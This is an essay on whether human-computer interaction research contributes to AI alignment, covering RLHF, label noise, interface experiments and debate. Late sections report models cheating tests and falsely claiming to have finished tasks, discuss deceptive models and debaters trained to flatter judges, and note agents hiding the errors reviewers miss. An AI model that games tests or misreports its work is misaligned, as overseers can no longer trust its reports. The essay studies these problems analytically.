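# Human-computer interaction research as a contributor to AI alignment: the arguments and the evidence so far

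## What the two fields study, and where people enter AI training and use

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, without harmful side effects. People disagree about what a system should be aligned with. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) cites a list of candidates from the philosopher Iason Gabriel: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can easily differ. For example, an assistant could follow an instruction to shorten a contract by deleting the termination clause, but the user almost certainly does not intend that.

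Human-computer interaction (HCI) studies how people use computer systems and how to design and test those systems for them. It draws on computer science, psychology and design. HCI researchers watch people work with a system, record how long they take and where they go wrong, then change the interface and observe again. The interface is everything through which a person sees a system's behaviour and responds to it, including buttons, screens, the wording of a question and the answers a form permits.

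### Norman's two gulfs

Much HCI work starts from two ideas that the cognitive scientist Don Norman introduced in the 1980s. *Gulfs of Execution and Evaluation* (2001), a university course handout, refers students to his chapter in the 1986 collection *User Centered System Design*. The gulf of execution is the gap between having a goal and knowing how to use the device to reach it. The gulf of evaluation is the effort needed to work out what state the device is in and whether the goal is closer.

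Norman (2013), in *The Design of Everyday Things*, illustrates the gulfs of execution and evaluation with a filing cabinet. His landlady wanted some papers from the top drawer. The handle was clearly meant to be pulled, and a slider on it showed how to release the catch, so at first there was hardly any gulf of execution. Then the drawer stuck. Nothing on the cabinet indicated what else to try, and as Norman twisted and pushed the front panel, he could not tell whether he was getting closer to opening it. He finally hit it and it opened. The landlady apologised for being bad at mechanical things, but Norman thought the cabinet was at fault.

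He also breaks an action into seven stages. A person forms a goal, plans, specifies and performs an action, then perceives the result, interprets it and compares it with the goal. *Gulf of Execution and Evaluation*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates the gulf of execution by contrasting an online checkout that has a long series of forms with Amazon's one-click ordering, which narrows the gulf by reducing the order to a single press. Its example of the gulf of evaluation is copying a large number of files, where a spinning cursor leaves the user unsure what is happening.

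AI systems change what the person supplies. In a word processor the user picks an operation, such as deleting a word. With a generative model, as Terry and colleagues point out, the user describes an outcome and leaves the operations to the system. Their running example is the request "Write me a TODO app", which omits the programming language, the platform and the features. The user must then find out whether the resulting code does what they wanted, possibly without being able to read it. (Terry and colleagues go on to replace Norman's two gulfs with three for such systems.)

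### Training a model on human judgments

OpenAI built InstructGPT in 2022 with a recipe that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats as canonical. A chat assistant built this way begins as a base model, a network trained to predict the next piece of text across a very large sample of the web. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model may extend the pattern with a question about the capital of Germany.

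People first take part in training by writing examples. In the InstructGPT recipe, they write most of the roughly 10,000 example requests and answers, and developers fine-tune the base model on these until it answers questions. People also write rules, such as OpenAI's published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Developers who buy human judgments from a data vendor also agree on written instructions for the task, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. Outsiders do not know how much the Model Spec shapes those instructions.

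The next task is comparison. An annotator is a person who rates, ranks or compares AI outputs to produce training or evaluation data. In the simplest version, the assistant generates two answers to one prompt and the annotator marks the better one. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) reports that OpenAI had its annotators rank four to nine answers at a time. Most of this is contract work. Lambert says a typical contract might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and that buyers should expect to throw away more of the early batches than the late ones. Ordinary users also do some of it. *DxHF* (Shi and four colleagues, 2025) reproduces a ChatGPT screen that asks casual users to compare answers.

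Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how highly people would rate the answer. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on 33,000 prompts.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant generates answers to a batch of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. No annotator needs to review anything during this step. Training a model to score well on a reward model fitted to human judgments is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the reward model only approximates what people want, optimising too far for its scores makes the answers worse, so developers add a penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting behaviour.

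The usual link between the annotators' choices and the reward is the Bradley–Terry model. It is a preference model, meaning a mathematical assumption about how a person's choices arise from what they value. It gives each answer a reward r and assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

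Suppose r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. Rewards of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, since only the difference enters the formula. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal rewards give 50%.

Training reverses this calculation, inferring rewards from choices. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the annotator chose. With the rewards above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks A and 1.31 if the annotator picks B, so a less probable choice changes the parameters more. If 73 out of 100 annotators choose A, the average loss is lowest when the difference in reward is the logarithm of 73/27, which is about 1. The other 27 choices only narrow this difference, and they narrow it by the same amount whether those annotators had different tastes or had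 skimmed the answers.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process. On that reading, the reward represents whatever aspects of an answer the annotators used to judge it, for the kinds of answers they saw.

Training recipes have grown considerably since 2022, and people no longer do all the work in them. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million mostly machine-written example answers, then about a million preference pairs, then a short run of reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer. AI models now also supply many of the comparisons, sometimes following principles that people wrote. Some reward models are generative, meaning they write a critique of an answer before scoring it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) presents a set of human-annotated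 comparisons and uses it to train both generative and conventional Bradley–Terry reward models.

According to Lambert, machine-written text has largely replaced human-written text for example answers. For preference data, academic studies find that AI judgments perform comparably to human ones, yet the leading laboratories still guard their human comparisons as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, models do much of the scoring, but people still create the benchmarks and establish the ground truth, meaning the answers treated as correct.

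### Checking answers and approving actions

Once the assistant is in use, the person who asked the question has to check the answer. Terry and colleagues divide this work into verifying that an output does what the person intended and understanding the output at all. Both are quick when the output is a picture of a dog, but other outputs can be too difficult even for experts. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees to examine a machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, and after four years they could not certify that the proof was correct.

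Annotators face the same difficulty during training, and their errors carry over into the reward model. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably check unaided. In one such method, a second model summarises a long answer and marks possible problems in it. The annotator still makes the decision, but bases it partly on what the second model picked out.

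Approving actions is a newer task. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools on a person's behalf, such as editing files, running programs or sending messages. Developers commonly have an agent ask for permission before certain steps. For example, an agent asked to tidy a project folder might propose deleting forty files and show one button to allow it and another to refuse. The interface's designers choose whether to list the forty names. The person's answer determines what happens next on their own computer, whether or not it is later used to train a model. People may also need to step in after a task has started, and Terry and colleagues point to research in both AI safety and HCI on the need for ways to interrupt a running system.

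### Three ways to study an interface

In a user study, people carry out tasks with a system while researchers record their performance, behaviour or opinions. The data can include completion times, errors, mouse movements, questionnaire answers, or what participants say when asked to think aloud. User studies are useful for finding where people get stuck and what they wrongly believe about a system. Lambert lists several open questions of this kind about preference data, such as whether repeated labelling shifts an annotator's preferences, and whether annotators follow the instructions or their own values. A study of a single interface cannot show how much of the result the interface caused, because there is nothing to compare it with. Participants' opinions can also be misleading, since people can enjoy a tool that makes them less accurate. A student who spends an hour in a laboratory may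 also behave quite differently from someone who labels answers for a living.

An interface comparison is a user study in which participants do the same task with two or more interfaces, so that researchers can measure the interface's effect. For example, the system in *DxHF* breaks two long answers into short factual claims and links the claims that match. To compare it with plain text, researchers would keep the questions, answers and instructions the same, change only the display, and count how often participants pick the better answer with each display.

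That count requires a ground truth, which may not exist when the choice is a matter of taste. Researchers then measure speed or agreement between annotators instead of accuracy. If the new display differs from the old one in four ways, researchers cannot tell from the comparison which of the four mattered. The comparison also measures people's judgments, so it does not show what a model trained on those judgments would do.

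In a within-subjects design, every participant uses every interface, so differences between people, such as reading speed, largely cancel out. But the order of the interfaces can affect the results, because participants improve with practice, get tired, and carry habits from one interface to the next. Researchers usually have half the participants start with one interface and half with the other, and they rotate the questions so that nobody judges the same pair of answers twice. This balances practice and fatigue but may not fix habits. A participant who learned to check facts one at a time from the list of claims may keep doing so with the plain text, which shrinks the measured difference between the two interfaces.

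In a between-subjects design, researchers randomly assign each participant to only one interface, so habits can't carry over from one to the other. This design needs more participants for the same precision, because differences between people add noise to the comparison between interfaces. Suppose scores have variance s² on both interfaces, and each person's scores on the two have correlation c. The estimated difference then has variance 2s²(1 − c)/n when n people use both interfaces, and 2s²/n when two separate groups of n use one each. If c is 0.6, a within-subjects study with 40 people is as precise as a between-subjects study with 200.

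The last method, the design taxonomy, involves no participants. It classifies the choices a designer can make, and researchers use it to describe existing interfaces and find untried ones. Shi's taxonomy has five parts: which outputs the system selects for judgment, how it transforms them into something visible, how it displays them, what the person can do to explore them, and what form the feedback takes. He fills in all five for six existing interfaces, and a table like that makes it easy to see that two designs differ only in their display. It can also show that a combination appears in none of the rows, but not whether designers overlooked it or tried it and dropped it without publishing.

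## The argument that alignment depends on interaction design

A user study can show that an interface changes what people do. Showing that it also changes what an AI system does requires a further argument, and researchers have offered four. These are not all meant to support the same conclusion. The modest claim is that, other things being equal, the way people interact with a system affects how well aligned it is. The strong claim is that alignment is an HCI problem, meaning that the work left to do on aligning AI systems is mostly designing the interaction well.

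### Judgments that vary with presentation

Shi makes the first argument, which runs as follows:

1. Developers train models on human judgments.
2. People judge the same outputs differently when they see them presented differently.
3. Therefore the interface affects what developers train the model to do.

He complains that alignment researchers treat the interface as "an implementation detail". His example is InstructGPT, whose annotators ranked several answers at once because this produced comparisons faster. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and each answer appears in eight of them. The reward model overfitted to these overlapping comparisons until OpenAI changed the training procedure to process all the comparisons from one prompt together. So a decision about the annotation screen led to a change in the training code. The second premise also requires that people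 who rank nine answers express different preferences from people who see two at a time, and the example doesn't show this.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for that premise. It examines PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording. An annotator's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

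Some of these differences may have nothing to do with wording. In PRISM, a second dataset, annotators sometimes scored an identical exchange more than once, and one of them gave "Hello" and its routine reply scores of 10, 50 and 100. PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so there is no way to tell how many of its large differences would have appeared without the rewording. Moreover, the rewording changed the material being judged and left the annotation screen the same.

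Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, randomly assigned people to different versions of the screen. Participants learned a small grid game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then chose between pairs of short routes. They could sensibly prefer either the route that had earned more points so far or the route with the better decisions in it. A route that collects a coin while leading away from the destination does well by the first standard but badly by the second.

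One group saw each route's points, another saw a number measuring how far the route's decisions fell short of the best available, and a control group saw neither. Each group had about 40 people. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but their choices shifted towards the routes favoured by the number they saw. The researchers also trained reward functions on each group's choices. At most training set sizes, the reward functions from the two groups that saw numbers led to near-optimal driving more often than those from the control group.

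Other changes had less consistent effects. Teaching people to apply one of the standards shifted their choices towards it, but only the training on decision quality produced better reward functions. Rewording the question shifted choices significantly in some settings and not in others. The displayed numbers came from the game's true scoring rule, which a developer collecting real preferences would not have. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore present the display experiment as a proof of concept. They also note that most RLHF for language models concerns single answers, where the difference between the two standards largely disappears.

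Both of Shi's premises are therefore true at least some of the time, and his modest conclusion follows. How much the interface affects the trained model depends on what kind of variation the interface introduces.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose that a proportion p of attentive annotators would prefer answer A to answer B, and that slips reverse each label at random with probability e. A then collects the labels of people who prefer it and don't slip, plus those of people who prefer B and do:

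observed share for A = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p(1 − 2e) + e

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

observed share − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

If e is below one half, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, so the better-liked answer still receives the larger observed share. Its lead, however, shrinks in proportion to 1 − 2e. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the smaller lead takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

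The table works this through for p = 73%, the figure that a reward difference of about 1 produces in the Bradley–Terry model.

| Random error rate e | Observed share for A | Reward difference the model infers | Labels needed, relative to no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.0% | 0.99 | 1 |
| 10% | 68.4% | 0.77 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 63.8% | 0.57 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 59.2% | 0.37 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 54.6% | 0.18 | 25 |

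The same formula appears in work on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that adjusts a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. *ROPO* (2024) contains a proof that DPO trained on randomly flipped labels settles on exactly these diluted probabilities. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show how to undo the dilution. Their loss function subtracts e times the loss for the opposite label and rescales the result, so that on average the flips cancel. The error of the resulting model is then at most of the order of

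1/(1 − 2e) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of adjustable parameters and n the number of comparisons. Holding this bound constant again requires n to grow as 1/(1 − 2e)². The proof assumes a simple class of models, training data that cover the relevant answers well, and a known flip rate, which in practice Chowdhury and colleagues tune by cross-validation.

An interface that only reduces random errors mostly saves money. Cutting the error rate from 30% to 20% would reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, which could save a lot. But a developer could get the same result by buying more labels collected with the old interface.

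Systematic errors, however, can reverse which answer comes out ahead. Suppose p is still 73%, but a third of annotators do not read the answers. If they toss a coin, A gets two-thirds of 73% plus half of the remaining third, which is 65%. If they pick the longer answer, and that is B, A gets only two-thirds of 73%, or 49%, and B comes out ahead. Collecting a million more labels would estimate the 49% more precisely, and the assistant would still learn to write longer answers. The correction for random flips doesn't help either, because it widens the gap between the two shares without changing which is larger.

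Even random labelling errors can produce a systematic bias if they are more common for some qualities than others. Suppose annotators value accuracy and politeness equally, at 2 units of reward each. Politeness is obvious, so they mislabel only 5% of pairs that differ in politeness. Inaccuracy is hard to spot, so they mislabel 30% of pairs that differ in accuracy. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these pairs would assign 1.68 units to politeness and 0.63 to accuracy, and would score a polite but false answer above a blunt but accurate one. An interface that made factual errors easier to see would correct this imbalance, but collecting more labels of the same kind would not.

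Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some errors in real preference data are of this sort. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators rated requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, so inconsistency does not average out. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from the scale itself. The data also do not establish which group's verdicts were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a reward model.

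They consider the objection that better statistics could handle all this. For example, a developer who knows that annotators favour length can include length in the model and subtract its effect. They answer that the available noise models would not distinguish between people who have no opinion, people whose opinion depends on the wording and people who misread the task, and these call for different remedies. Subtracting a bias towards length is also difficult in practice, because someone first has to suspect the bias and then separate it from a real liking for thorough answers. Researchers cannot do this with labels from one interface alone. They also need a ground truth, or labels for the same answers from an interface on which length is less conspicuous.

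### Wants that form on seeing the result

Shi's argument concerns training. Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, begin with what happens after release:

1. Training before release can fit a system only to wishes that people already have.
2. People often find out what they want by seeing what the system produces.
3. Therefore training before release cannot settle whether the system will do what its users want.

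They call the usual approach of training a model and then deploying it "necessary, but increasingly insufficient", especially for agents. In their example, a user at Columbia University asks an agent for an "affordable and convenient" flight to a conference near Washington. The agent proposes flying from LaGuardia to the closer of two Washington airports for under $400. The user then replies that JFK would be fine if it saved at least $100. The user had not thought of that figure beforehand, so no preference dataset could have contained it.

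*SPEAR* is a position paper with invented examples, but decades of psychology research support the second premise. Ghafouri and colleagues review this work, including experiments from 1971 in which people chose one option over another and then gave the rejected option the higher score. Psychologists call such preferences constructed, meaning that people form them when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind.

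The conclusion is slightly too strong. Developers cannot know before release what a user will say about JFK, but they can train an agent to make a provisional proposal, state its assumptions and ask, as the agent in the example already does. Adding a chat window would not fix an agent that had learned to book the first flight it found. The agent has to learn what the user wants through the interaction, but developers can prepare it for that in training as well as in the interface.

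A harder problem is that if people form wishes in response to what they see, the system influences those wishes by choosing what to show. If the agent had first shown a cheap flight from JFK, the user might have accepted it and never thought about LaGuardia. The two versions of the agent would then leave the same person satisfied with different flights, so satisfaction ratings wouldn't show which version was better aligned, and there might be no prior wish to judge them against. Long and Chilton discuss a related case where an agent saves the $100 trade-off and keeps applying it. The trade-off becomes a habit because the user keeps accepting it, but this doesn't establish that it still suits them.

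### Alignment methods as claims about people

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, made the third argument well before ChatGPT existed. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, reason roughly like this:

1. Some alignment methods work only if people can make certain judgments well.
2. Whether people can make them is a question about psychology that needs experiments to answer.
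3. Therefore anyone who wants to rely on these methods needs experiments on people.

Their main example is debate, a proposed method of scalable oversight. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a person judges which gave the most true and useful information, and both systems are trained to win. The hope is that the most convincing argument available is an honest one, so that the judge can reach answers they could not have found alone. In one illustration, a debater rejects Bali as a holiday destination because a passport would not arrive in time, and the other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to know either fact in advance.

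Whether debate works depends on the judge. Debate improves on a judge's unaided opinion if the judge gives up a bias once a debater exposes it. But if the judge enjoys hearing the bias confirmed, debaters win by flattering it, and training will make them good at that. Irving and Askell suspected that there is a threshold of judging ability above which debate helps and below which it makes matters worse. They did not know whether people are above it, and they could not find out by proving theorems about the training algorithm.

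They proposed to find out by having people play the AI debaters. This adapts the "Wizard of Oz" method from HCI, in which a person secretly stands in for a machine that nobody has built yet. Here, though, the participants would know. In their first informal trials, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was. The judge saw only what the debaters chose to mark and, at the end, a single pixel from each. The honest debater usually won. But a judge could expose the liar by asking both sides to spend fifteen seconds naming details of the picture, because people find it hard to invent details quickly. An AI system might do this easily, so an honest win in this game could be misleading.

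Two further trials used questions from theoretical computer science. In the first, the judge was present but said very little, and sided with the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater did not realise it. In the second, the judge could ask questions throughout, and both the judge and everyone who later read the transcript identified the honest debater. The two debates also differed in topic, and two debates prove very little. Still, letting the judge ask questions freely is a change to the interface, and it addressed the problem in the first debate.

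OpenAI acted on the argument to some extent. When it announced the paper, it said it was hiring full-time social scientists to run such experiments. One of the original reasons for using human debaters no longer applies, because language models can now argue fluently, but human judges are still needed wherever a method relies on them.

I find little to dispute in either premise, but the conclusion covers only methods that depend on human judgment. Training on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check does not rely on assumptions about human psychology. The conclusion is also not specific to HCI. Irving and Askell call for experimental psychologists, economists, political scientists and others, and mention HCI mainly as the source of a technique. Some of their questions would arise with any interface, such as whether a good judge of debates about physics is also a good judge of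 debates about ethics. Others are about interaction design, such as whether limiting debaters to calm, factual statements makes debates easier to judge.

They also acknowledged that the experiments could fail. They worried most about a false positive, in which honesty wins because human debaters lie badly, and developers then adopt a method that fails with more skilful liars. They thought that relative findings, such as that one debate format is more reliable than another, might carry over to future systems better than a finding that debate works. Comparing interfaces produces relative findings of this kind.

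### Alignment as human-centred computing

The only one of the four arguments that reaches the strong claim is also the shortest. Gilbert (2024), in *HCC Is All You Need*, argues in about a page that alignment is a type of human-centred computing (HCC), a field that includes HCI:

1. Alignment, in its sensible form, means bringing a complex technology into line with what people want from it.
2. Bringing technologies into line with what people want from them is what human-centred computing does.
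3. Therefore alignment is a type of human-centred computing.

The sensible form, as he defines it, is work on making systems respect human intentions and values. He distinguishes this from the concerns about artificial general intelligence amid which the word "alignment" became popular. He lists questions that his field has studied for over forty years, including which people a designer has in mind, how to learn what they want, how stable their wants are and whether a technology is good for them. He says that if alignment researchers recognised the overlap, they could use the field's existing methods and findings instead of reinventing them under new names.

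He then restates the argument as an equation, as a joke about the conventions of machine-learning papers:

{(AI, L) : L ∈ 𝓛, AI ∈ arg min over AI′ of ∫ L(AI′, h) dh} ⊂ HCC

Here L measures how badly an AI system serves a human want h, and the integral adds up L over everything people want. The systems that make the total as small as possible, paired with the measures they minimise, form a subset of human-centred computing.

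Gilbert's equation usefully separates two kinds of work, though perhaps unintentionally. The first is deciding what belongs in L and in the space of human wants, which is plausibly a job for human-centred computing. The second is the "arg min", finding a system that minimises the total. Most technical alignment research tries to carry out this second step or to check that training has done so. The step can fail even when the goal is specified perfectly, because training can produce a system that pursues something else.

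The argument's weakness is that it classifies research by its aim. Cardiologists and makers of hospital software both want patients to recover, but neither field is a branch of the other, since they need different knowledge. If Gilbert defined human-centred computing broadly enough to cover any work that makes computers do what people want, his conclusion would be true by definition, but it wouldn't show whether people trained in HCI know how to do that work. Even without the classification, his practical advice is sound, because forty years of research on finding out what people want is worth reading before starting again.

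### Whether HCI researchers need to do it

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, agrees with part of this argument. In a blog post on the dispute, she accepts that collecting preferences raises questions about people, such as how to design a forced choice and how much one annotator can reasonably provide. But she expects the most relevant research on these questions to come from psychophysics, which studies how physical stimuli relate to perception, or from decision science. She also thinks machine-learning researchers can probably answer the questions themselves, and that this may be quicker than finding their way around a field as large and varied as HCI.

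Researchers who work on reinforcement learning ran the grid-game experiments, which supports her point. None of this counts against the modest claim, because if longer answers attract undeserved votes, the reward model is wrong no matter who discovers it. Her point does count against the strong claim, at least as a claim about who has the expertise. But she does not dwell on the problem that machine-learning researchers, though they may be able to do this work, have made almost no effort to ask whether the responses they collect are preferences at all, according to Ghafouri and colleagues.

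Hullman thinks the real value of HCI is its readiness to question the objective. She compares this to asking a statistician about a messy dataset and hearing that the question requires different data. For example, designers of a visualisation tool for experts on disease outbreaks expected to need to display numerical uncertainty. By working with the experts, they learned that the larger uncertainty came from differences in data quality between places. Only the experts knew about these differences, so a better chart of the original numbers would not have helped. Hullman doubts that alignment researchers want this kind of advice, though, and thinks HCI researchers who want to be heard should first learn machine learning.

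### AI feedback and automated research

Another objection is that AI feedback and automatic checking are replacing human annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that human preference data may become less important, but reply that it remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. They add that developers who use a model as a judge still assume that the human ratings behind it measured something stable.

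This is only a partial answer. An interface for comparing two chat answers is worth less if a company buys a tenth as many comparisons, but the human judgments that remain tend to have more influence. A badly worded principle, unlike a careless label, affects every comparison an AI judge makes with it. Because the judge applies the principle consistently, the error is systematic, and more AI feedback cannot repair it.

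Automation now extends to alignment research itself. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Irving is one of its four authors. It cites work from 2026 in which agents tried to raise a score called performance gap recovered. People devised the score, which measures how much of a strong model's ability developers can draw out when a weaker model supplies the labels. In the early stages of automation that the paper describes, people also set the research directions and decide whether the evidence shows that the next model is safe. Later, agents would take over most of this work, and people would act more like a funding body that reviews the results of its grants.

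Reviewing such results is difficult because much of the reviewing consists of what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model shows about a larger one. Agents trained on reviewers' approval learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, which leaves the ones they miss.

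The errors may also be correlated, because the agents share weights and training data. Suppose ten papers estimate the same risk, with errors of equal variance and a correlation of 0.3 between any two. The variance of their average is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 times that of a single paper, which is higher than the average of three independent papers would have. Adding more papers never brings the figure below 0.3. A reader who treated the ten as independent would put it at 0.1 and be far too confident.

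This supports Irving's 2019 argument, since a plan for automated research is also partly a claim about what human reviewers can detect, but it gives much less support to the strong claim. Bowkis and colleagues recommend selecting and training the judges and improving the interfaces for review, for example by requiring agents to point out their important decisions. They expect that these measures together will probably be insufficient, because human judgment has limits that no presentation removes. They look instead to breaking hard judgments into easier ones, or to training on easier tasks in the hope that the ability carries over to harder ones, and they regard both as unsolved.

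### Deceptive models

A commenter on Hullman's post raised the objection that alignment researchers would probably press hardest. It concerned a powerful system that no one fully understands, which contains a goal that conflicts with human goals and is clever enough to manipulate people in pursuing it. The commenter could not see how a better user interface would address this, and thought it was mostly a technical problem for machine learning. Hullman replied that she doesn't expect HCI to solve many of the specific problems that machine-learning researchers group under alignment, but argued that its habit of considering people's needs at every stage serves the same broad aim.

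That reply gives up the strong claim, and I think rightly, because changing the interface does not change what a model is trying to do. A clearer display could even help a deceptive model by making its false account more persuasive. Gilbert avoids this problem only by restricting his argument to the sensible kind of alignment, and that restriction is hard to maintain. Bowkis and colleagues report developers' test results in which models already behave dishonestly without any grand plan. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

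Interfaces can still affect whether people discover that an agent is lying. Suppose an agent reports that it has finished a task and that all the tests pass. If the screen shows only this report, the user has to rely on the agent's honesty. If it also shows the computer's record of the test results and any test files the agent edited, the user has evidence that the agent did not write. A user who catches the lie can reject the work, and a developer who catches it in training can avoid rewarding it. The next version may then become honest or only harder to catch, depending on how training changes the model.

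## Using design taxonomies to find what has not been tried

A design taxonomy can help researchers choose which interface to test, since each combination of design choices missing from its table is a possible study. To build a taxonomy, researchers first list the decisions a designer has to make.

The list of decisions can come from theory or from the examples themselves. Shi took his mainly from visualisation research, where older reference models describe how raw data becomes a picture that people can explore. The resulting stages are tidy, but they leave out decisions that matter for feedback and not for charts. For example, none of the five stages covers the wording of the question or the training annotators receive, although both shifted people's choices in some of the grid-game experiments.

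### Shi's five stages

Three of the stages run from the AI system to the person. In data sampling, the system selects outputs for people to judge, aiming to gain as much information as possible from each judgment. Shi mentions active learning, in which software uses a model's current uncertainty to pick the next question. If a reward model gives answer A a 95% chance of being preferred, the annotator's choice carries about 0.29 bits of information on average, against 1 bit at 50%. Uncertainty is an imperfect guide, though, because a prediction of 50% can also mean that people are split, in which case one more vote changes little.

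Visual transformation turns the selected outputs into a form a person can view. Two short video clips can be shown directly. Two versions of a program are harder to compare because the annotator has to read both and perhaps run them, so a second model might process them first. The interactive display then links this representation to the original material and lets the person examine the details.

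In the other two stages, information passes from the person back to the system. In the analysis and interaction stage, the person explores and compares the outputs before deciding. In the feedback stage, the system records the decision as a selection, ranking or rating and converts it into training data.

Shi demonstrates the model on two systems that he helped to build. One, interactive groupwise comparison, collects preferences about the movements of simulated agents. It groups similar recorded movements using dynamic time warping, which can match movements of different speeds, and draws the groups as a branching circular chart. Lines on the chart show earlier preferences and suggest what to compare next. The annotator selects two groups, watches them side by side and prefers one, and the system samples pairs from the two groups for training. Shi reports that this reduces the work without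 lowering the quality of the labels.

The other system is DxHF, the display of linked claims. A language model extracts the claims, the display fades those less relevant to the question, and keywords label the links. The annotator can reorder the claims, return to the full text or select a keyword to find every claim about it, and then chooses one answer. Both systems fit the five stages well, but Shi chose them himself and had inside knowledge of them, so this is weak evidence that the five-stage model suits other people's interfaces.

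### Empty and near-identical cells

The table shortens Shi's descriptions of his six interfaces. The first three collect feedback on reinforcement-learning agents, and the last three on language models. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's 2022 work on training a helpful and harmless assistant.

| Interface | Data sampling | Visual transformation | Interactive display | Analysis and interaction | Feedback |
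|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preferences | Random, from current policy | Two clips | – | Choose left, right, tie or "can't tell" | One preference |
| Visual cluster ranking | Random, from mixed policy | Map that places similar states together | Point at a dot to see the state | Draw round clusters and type their order | Ranking, converted to pairs |
| Groupwise comparison | Random, from current policy | Circular chart of grouped behaviours | Click a branch to show its group | Explore the chart and select two groups | Group preference, sampled as pairs |
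| HH-RLHF | From the same or different models | Two texts | – | Choose one | One preference |
| InstructGPT | 4–9 answers from different checkpoints | List of texts | – | Rank from best to worst | Ranking, converted to pairs |
| DxHF | From the same or different models | Two lists of linked claims | Switch between claims and full text | Select a claim or keyword to highlight matches | One preference |

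Three of the six interfaces, including two of the three for language models, have no entry for interactive display, so their annotators had no tools for exploring what they were judging. The feedback entries are nearly alike because every interface ends up with pairwise comparisons, which don't record how much better an annotator thought an answer was, or why. Shi suggests that future interfaces could also collect ratings, corrections, demonstrations and descriptions.

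The sampling cells are similar too. None of the six interfaces uses active learning, but researchers had tried it years before any of them existed. Shi's references include work on it from 2012 and 2014. The table alone could therefore mislead someone looking for untried ideas.

Some cells in the table depend on judgment calls. Shi puts pointing at a dot in one system under "interactive display", but puts selecting a claim to highlight its matches in another system under "analysis and interaction". A second coder might well have put both in the same column, and Shi does not report having a second coder check the table. He calls it a preliminary exploration and invites others to extend it.

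Adding more rows would correct some of this, but most combinations would stay empty. Suppose a simpler version of the model had two options for sampling, four for transformation, two for display, two for interaction and four for feedback. That would allow 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 128 combinations, and six interfaces could fill at most six. Many of the other 122 would be bad ideas, such as a circular chart for comparing two one-line answers. Researchers therefore need a separate reason to think that filling an empty cell would help.

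### Agreeing on the task, the method and the result

Shi's model starts once there is an output to judge, whereas Terry and colleagues classify the whole exchange between a user and an AI system into three objectives. Specification alignment means agreeing on what the system should produce. For example, a coding assistant asked to write a TODO app could first reply that it will use JavaScript and HTML and let users add and delete items, and the user could correct this plan before any code exists. Process alignment means agreeing on how to do the work, such as which libraries and coding style to use. Evaluation alignment, the only objective that Shi's model covers, means helping the user assess the result. For the TODO app, this could involve running the program in an isolated environment, or adding comments and a diagram to the code.

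Each objective has a matching gulf, and the three gulfs revise Norman's gulfs of execution and evaluation. The gulf of execution splits into a specification gulf and a process gulf. The specification gulf lies between what users want and what they manage to convey, and it includes their uncertainty about what the system can do. The process gulf exists because the system may reach the outcome in a way that people would not. An image generator that starts from random noise, for example, works unlike any painter. The process gulf also extends into the gulf of evaluation, because seeing how a system reached an answer can help someone check it. The rest of the gulf of evaluation is the validation gulf, the difficulty of verifying and understanding the output. Terry and colleagues think it may be impossible to bridge their gulfs completely for sufficiently advanced systems, whereas Norman thought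 good design could bridge his.

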